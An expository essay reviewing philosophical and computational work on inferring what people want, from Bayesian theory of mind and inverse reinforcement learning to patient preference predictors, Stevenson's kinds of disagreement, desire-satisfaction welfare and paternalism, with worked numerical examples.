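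Correlations work well for music, but de Font-Reaulx gives two reasons why they will not work for everything. Many situations are too personal to have close parallels in data about other people, and unprecedented events have no parallels.

He argues that people already make such predictions in another way. He does not know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and uninjured and a scorpion would threaten both. Similarly, we can predict that people would not want a catastrophe that has never happened, because it would destroy things they already care about.

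An unfamiliar animal would be a better test than a scorpion, because someone who had merely noticed that most people dislike scorpions could also predict the cousin's reaction to one. Suppose biologists discover a small blue frog that is deadly to touch. Nobody has surveyed attitudes to this frog, and people tend to like frogs, but we can still predict that the cousin would not want it in his bedroom. If the biologists then announced that the frog was harmless after all, we could predict that he would mind it less. A harmless scorpion might still horrify him, which would suggest that injury was not his only concern.

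The prediction about the cousin also depends on a generalisation about other people, because De Font-Reaulx's only reason to think he wants to be healthy is that nearly everyone does. We can therefore reason from common ends to the means people will want, but this reasoning does not tell us what the ends are. It is also less useful for desires that are not instrumental. De Font-Reaulx lists things people want, including burgers, freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool, and says they have no obvious common denominator. If a woman wants Liverpool to score for its own sake, we could not have worked this out from her other ends and her beliefs about football.

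### From actions to desires

De Font-Reaulx builds on Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models of how people infer what others want and believe. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman who is walking down the street when she suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand and set off for her next destination. Their method for comparing such explanations has four steps:

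1. List the goals she might have, and give each one a probability before taking her actions into account.
2. For each goal, work out how someone with that goal would probably act in those surroundings, assuming that she usually takes an efficient route but sometimes does not.
3. Find how likely her actual movements would be under each goal.
4. Use Bayes' rule to combine these figures with the initial probabilities.

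In symbols,

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second step assumes that people are roughly rational. According to *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), this assumption is what allows an observer to choose among an infinite number of possible explanations.

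The same method can take mistaken beliefs into account. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would take this can 90% of the time if he wanted anchovies and 10% of the time if he wanted tuna, because the cans look similar. If we initially thought the two desires equally likely, we should now be 90% confident that he wants anchovies. But suppose we know that he hates them, and so gave this desire an initial probability of only 0.05. The new probability is

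(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32,

so he has probably picked up the wrong can.

Baker and colleagues compared their models with people's judgments in experiments with 16 participants each. Participants watched dots, which the researchers described as aliens, move around a simple maze with three marked destinations. In the first experiment, they judged where each alien was heading as it moved. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. Participants took the surroundings into account, so if an alien went around a wall with a gap in it, they thought it less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached sooner through the gap.

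The best model, which allowed goals to change along the way, had correlations of 0.97 and 0.95 with participants' average judgments in the two experiments. But a crude rule, that the alien was heading for whatever it had last moved towards, did almost as well, with 0.96 and 0.91. The better evidence for the model comes from the few cases where the two made different predictions. When an alien's last step fitted two destinations equally well, participants, like the model, chose between them using the earlier part of its path, which the rule ignores.

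These models assume that the alien knows the layout of the maze, so they infer its goal but not its beliefs. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a 2017 model by Baker and others that infers a person's beliefs, desires and perceptions together. The *AutoToM* system (2025) automatically chooses which mental states to include for each question. Even a model that includes all the right mental states can mistake a habit for a plan. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues point out that people often act out of habit, so their behaviour should not always be interpreted as rational planning.

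### From desires to other desires

De Font-Reaulx proposes using the same kind of inference between desires. If we know that Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccination would help, we can infer that she wants the vaccination and will probably have it. If we only see her getting vaccinated, we can infer that she wants the vaccination, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. We can then infer other desires she has never shown, such as a wish for colleagues with flu to stay at home.

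Inferring an end from a means is riskier than inferring a means from an end, because the same means can serve many ends. Suppose half the people in an office mind flu enough to want the vaccination for that reason, and 80% of people with any reason to get vaccinated do so, compared with 5% of people with none. If avoiding flu is the only reason anyone has, someone who gets vaccinated is 94% likely to mind flu. Now suppose the employer offers a bonus for getting vaccinated, and everybody wants it. Everyone then has a reason, so 80% get vaccinated whether or not they mind flu. Learning that Miriam got vaccinated therefore leaves the probability that she minds flu at 50%.

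We could also be right about the end and wrong about how much it matters to her. Suppose we learned that the vaccination was worth 15 to Miriam. By the earlier formula, flu could be worth −100 to her, with the vaccine reducing her risk by 0.15, or it could be worth −30, with the vaccine reducing her risk by 0.5. Both explain equally well why she wants the vaccination. But if she were offered a holiday worth 50 to her with a friend who was certain to give her flu, she would refuse in the first case and accept in the second.

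We could narrow the possibilities by asking Miriam how well she thinks the vaccine works, or by seeing whether she takes other precautions. But evidence about behaviour never leaves only one explanation. Baker and colleagues point out that a more complex goal can always fit an observed path better, because we can add a subgoal wherever the path turns. Their models address this by allowing subgoals to have a low initial probability. An observer of Miriam needs similar restraint, because anyone free to invent ends and beliefs can explain whatever she does.

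De Font-Reaulx says that the structure of human desires allows us to solve the value generalization problem. It does make the problem smaller, since we don't have to learn about every desire separately. But we would still have to learn people's ultimate ends, how much each one matters to them, and what they believe about a great many things. A person may not yet have any beliefs about the effects of a new technology. We might then be able to predict what she would want if she held a particular belief, but not which belief she would form.

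### Mistaking a means for a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer program infers what someone finds rewarding from what she does. It models her as trying to get as much reward as possible, and searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation a number for how good it is in itself. De Font-Reaulx thinks this kind of program might mistake Miriam's vaccination for something rewarding in itself.

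The error would matter if her circumstances changed. Either a reward of 15 for being vaccinated or a penalty of 100 for having flu could explain why she had the vaccination this autumn. But if she moved to a remote research station where there was no flu, only the reward would imply that she still wanted the vaccination. A machine that relied on that reward might keep arranging appointments that were no use to her.

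Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this mistake. If the program has a model of what causes flu, it can include a penalty for flu among the possible explanations, and observations of Miriam in different circumstances could favour that explanation. De Font-Reaulx agrees that reinforcement learning already has suitable tools, called world models, for representing what leads to what. But he says that, as far as he knows, no Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning has yet included a hierarchy of desires. The program would also have to represent Miriam's own beliefs. If she got a useless vaccine because she thought it worked, a program that used only the true facts about the vaccine could not explain her choice as a means to her end, and might treat the vaccination as rewarding after all.

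Researchers have also looked for causal connections among the attitudes that language models express. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, gave questionnaires about 17 values to two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. They varied the role each model played and amplified certain features of its internal activity. From the answers, they built a graph for each model showing which values affected which others. When they changed one value in new tests, the other changes the graphs predicted occurred in 57% to 74% of cases, but values that the graphs implied would stay the same changed in 46% to 56% of cases.

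For comparison, Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a causal graph guided by Schwartz's theory of values. The changes this graph predicted occurred in only 43% to 51% of cases. They conclude that the models' values are structured differently from human values. But the graph came from another language model's interpretation of a theory, not from experiments on people, so it is weak evidence about how human values affect each other.

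### Patients who cannot say what they want

Doctors sometimes need to know what an unconscious patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A common view is that relatives should choose what the patient would have chosen, but they are not very good at predicting this, and do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

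According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea of making these predictions statistically dates to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler made a formal proposal in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of people what treatment they would want in various situations and record characteristics such as age, education and religion. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, gives an example. If 90% of unmarried 34-year-old men with a college degree prefer one treatment to another, an algorithm could predict with 90% confidence that a patient who fits this description prefers it too, without any information about why these men prefer it.

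Sharadin compares such predictions with a puzzle about legal evidence. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and one company operates 99% of the blue buses in her city. In a civil case, she only has to show that the company is more likely than not responsible, but most American courts would want more than this statistic. Sharadin then imagines that you have left written instructions refusing palliative care, and that your doctors give it to you anyway because 99.94% of people like you want it. Nobody recommends this, but the statistic could be more reliable than your instructions, since people can be mistaken about their own preferences. Even then, you would still seem to have grounds for complaint. He concludes that anyone who thinks the problem is serious in law should worry about it in medicine too.

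One could object that the statistic would have been the same whatever you wanted, whereas your instructions came from your own ends and beliefs. But de Font-Reaulx would also have made the same prediction about Macron's cousin even if the cousin kept scorpions as pets. Knowing that people have reasons for what they want is different from having evidence of a particular person's reasons.

Evidence of why a patient would want a treatment can be important. Suppose two women of the same age and background would both have wanted artificial feeding, one because she hoped to recover and the other because she thought it was always wrong to stop feeding a patient. If their doctors establish that neither can recover, the first woman's reason no longer applies, but the second woman's still does. An algorithm that used only age and background would make the same prediction for both.

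Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor that might be able to distinguish between them. They would further train a language model on material from or about the patient, such as emails, medical decisions, and answers to questions about treatment. They argue that its predictions would reflect her own reasons and values more directly. When they wrote, they knew of no such system that had been built or tested.

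Some critics object that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we do not demand this of relatives. If a patient recently told her brother what treatment she would want, his report would be enough, even if he did not know why she wanted it. This is a good reply if she was talking about the situation she is now in, but if she was talking about a different one, her brother would need to know her reason to judge whether it still applied.

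Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, doubts that training a model to predict the next piece of a text makes it good at predicting medical preferences. He adds that seemingly irrelevant changes to the wording of a question can change a model's answer. His main moral worry is that a system designed to make accurate predictions could become more accurate by making people's preferences easier to predict, as systems that recommend videos may do. This could happen if people consulted the system while still deciding what treatment they would want, though not to a patient who was already permanently unconscious when the system first made a prediction about her.

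Whatever the method, nobody can check what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Researchers can only compare predictions with people's earlier answers to hypothetical questions, and Earp and colleagues note that people do not always choose what they said they would.

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, as when two doctors give different causes for the same illness. They disagree in attitude when they want things that cannot all happen, as when two friends who want to have dinner together prefer different restaurants. People can disagree in attitude without disagreeing in belief. In one of Stevenson's examples, a mother objects to her son John playing football because it is dangerous. He agrees that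 it is dangerous but wants to play anyway.

Stevenson thought that moral disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, but that the disagreement in attitude mainly distinguishes them from scientific disputes. Facts can settle a moral dispute if people's attitudes differ because their beliefs do. Otherwise, people might agree about all the facts and still disagree about what to do. Stevenson thought that they could then change each other's minds only by non-rational means, such as emotive language.

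Suppose Ana and Bea manage a care home and disagree about whether flu vaccination should be compulsory for staff. Both want only to prevent deaths among the residents. Ana thinks the rule would reduce infections, while Bea thinks so many staff would leave that the residents would be worse off. Good evidence from similar homes could settle this. But if they instead agreed about the effects and Bea thought it wrong to make anyone have an injection, that evidence would be irrelevant.

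Many disputes fall between these two cases, because people care about the same things to different degrees. Suppose both women want to save lives and both dislike compulsion. Ana would accept the rule if it prevented at least two deaths a year, and Bea would accept it only if it prevented at least ten. Both will reject the rule if they learn that it would prevent one death a year, and both will accept it if they learn that it would prevent fifteen. If it would prevent five, even the best evidence will not end their disagreement.

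Learning the facts can also create disagreements. The home's finance director might support the rule only because he expects it to reduce sick pay. If he and Ana learned that it would save lives but increase costs, they would no longer agree. People can also want what sounds like the same thing without sharing an end. Two candidates for one job both want to win, but each wants a different person to get the job. Kant joked about a king who claimed to agree perfectly with his brother Charles because they both wanted Milan.

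We therefore have to find out empirically which real disputes facts could settle. Explaining how a carbon tax works increased support for it in nearly all the countries that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied, so disagreement about the tax seems to depend partly on beliefs about its effects. By contrast, the Californians whom Ellsworth and Ross surveyed said that learning they were wrong about deterrence would not change their view of the death penalty. They may have mispredicted their own reactions, but if they were right, a dispute that sounds as if it is about deterrence is about something else, and evidence about deterrence might change each side's arguments without changing its position.

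Stevenson's claim that only non-rational persuasion remains once people agree on the facts is also open to doubt. Ana could point out that Bea already supports making staff wear masks, and ask why an injection is different. This gives Bea no new information about the effects of the rule, but it is still an argument. Bea might see no important difference and change her mind, or she might explain that an injection affects a person's body in a way that a mask does not. Stevenson could reply that the argument works only if Bea already wants to treat similar cases alike. That may be true, but many people do want this, and arguments can help them work out what treating similar cases alike requires.

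### The prisoner and the hacksaw

Why someone wants something also affects what counts as doing her good. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) defends the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, on which something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it. If the theory counted every desire, it would count some benefits twice.

Suppose a prisoner wants a hacksaw only so he can escape. He values escaping at 100 and thinks the hacksaw would increase his chance of escaping by 0.6, so the hacksaw is worth 60 to him as a means. The table compares two ways of calculating how well things turn out for him.

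| What happens | Counting both desires | Counting only the end |
|---|---|---|
| He gets the hacksaw but does not escape | 60 | 0 |
| He gets the hacksaw and escapes | 160 | 100 |
| A guard leaves the gate open and he escapes without it | 100 | 100 |

Counting both desires implies that the prisoner is better off escaping with the hacksaw than walking out through the gate. But once he is free, he has no reason to regret not having a hacksaw. Counting both also implies that he gains a good deal from the hacksaw even if it is too blunt to cut the bars and so of little use to him. The figure of 60 was an estimate of how much the hacksaw would help him escape. Once we know whether he escaped, we should not add that estimate to the value of the result.

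Escaping may also be a means, perhaps to living with his children. If so, we should count his life with his children and not the escape, and continue until we reach things he wants for their own sake. If he also wants freedom for its own sake, we should count that too. By the same rule, money can be part of a miser's welfare if he has come to want it for itself, but not if he still wants it only for what it can buy.

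Leaving out instrumental desires does not solve every problem with the theory. Barrett discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who meets an ill stranger on a train and comes to want her to recover. His desire could be intrinsic, but if she recovers and he never hears about it, he hardly seems better off. Barrett proposes counting only what a person wants for his own sake. For example, a father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and only the second desire would count.

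Here "for the sake of" refers to a person, whereas until now it has referred to an end. Barrett considers whether the difference is really one of ends, so that the father wants the award as a means either to his daughter's happiness or to his own pride. He thinks this could explain some cases but not all. Someone might want a friend's child to be safe as an end in itself, and want this either for the child's sake or for the parents'. If Barrett is right, we can't work out a person's interests even from all of her ends, because we also need to know for whose sake she has them.

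### The smoker with false beliefs

De Font-Reaulx ends his paper with the example of a man who wants to smoke because he falsely believes that it barely affects his health. If he knew the truth, he would not smoke. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help the man smoke, and leaves the question open.

Suppose the enjoyment of smoking is worth 20 to the man and a serious illness is worth −200. He thinks smoking does not affect his risk of illness, so it is worth 20 to him. In fact it increases the risk by 0.3, so with accurate beliefs it would be worth 20 − 60 = −40. His case differs from the prisoner's because he wants to smoke for enjoyment, not as a means to health, and his false belief makes him overlook the added risk of illness. Both calculations use his own ends, so we can think he would be better off not smoking without criticising what he ultimately wants.

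Peter Railton defends this kind of answer in "Moral Realism" (1986), which de Font-Reaulx cites. In his view, what is good for someone depends on what that person would want himself to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

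Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie because their needs differ. For example, a Lonnie who already knew everything about his illness would not need a doctor's advice, but the actual Lonnie might need it badly.

On Railton's view, the smoker's interests lie in not smoking, but smoking need not be against everyone's interests. If the man valued the enjoyment at 80 instead of 20, smoking would still be worth 20 to him with accurate beliefs, and his informed self might want him to continue. The view is harder to apply when information does more than correct a mistake. Vivid knowledge of every disease he could catch might leave the man too frightened to enjoy anything, and it is unclear whether his desires would then be a good guide to his interests.

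The objection from paternalism is that even if Railton is right about what is good for the smoker, it does not follow that anyone else may stop him from smoking. Adults generally have a right to make decisions about their own lives, including bad ones. An official who could overrule people by claiming to know what they would want with better information would also have great power, since nobody could consult a fully informed version of themselves to check his claim. He might be wrong about the facts or about their ends. For example, he could assume that illness was worth −200 to the smoker when it was really worth −50. At −50, smoking would be worth 20 − 15 = 5 to the smoker even if his beliefs were accurate.

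Mill discusses a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that he does not know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks someone may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might collapse but is not certain to, Mill thinks others should warn him and let him decide whether to take the risk.

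Smoking is more like the dangerous bridge, since the harm is uncertain and there is time to talk. A friend, or a machine, could tell the man about the risks and let him decide for himself. If he believes what he hears and no longer wants to smoke, his stated desire no longer conflicts with his interests. If he still wants to smoke, he may enjoy it more than we thought, or he may be addicted. A friend could still refuse to buy him cigarettes, which would interfere less than taking away the ones he has.

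Suppose a woman who is now unconscious left instructions refusing a ventilator because she believed that patients never come off one and did not want to live attached to a machine. Her doctors expect her to need one for three days, but it is too late to tell her. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* distinguishes substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, from choosing what best promotes her well-being. Both standards seem to favour using the ventilator, although her instructions forbid it.

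This conclusion requires good evidence of her reason, such as a note in her own words or a conversation her doctor remembers. If the doctors knew only that most people who refuse ventilators have the same false belief, she might still be one of the others, who know the facts and refuse for religious reasons or because they are ready to die. If the doctors overruled her because of what most people believe, she could make the same complaint as the patient in Sharadin's example.
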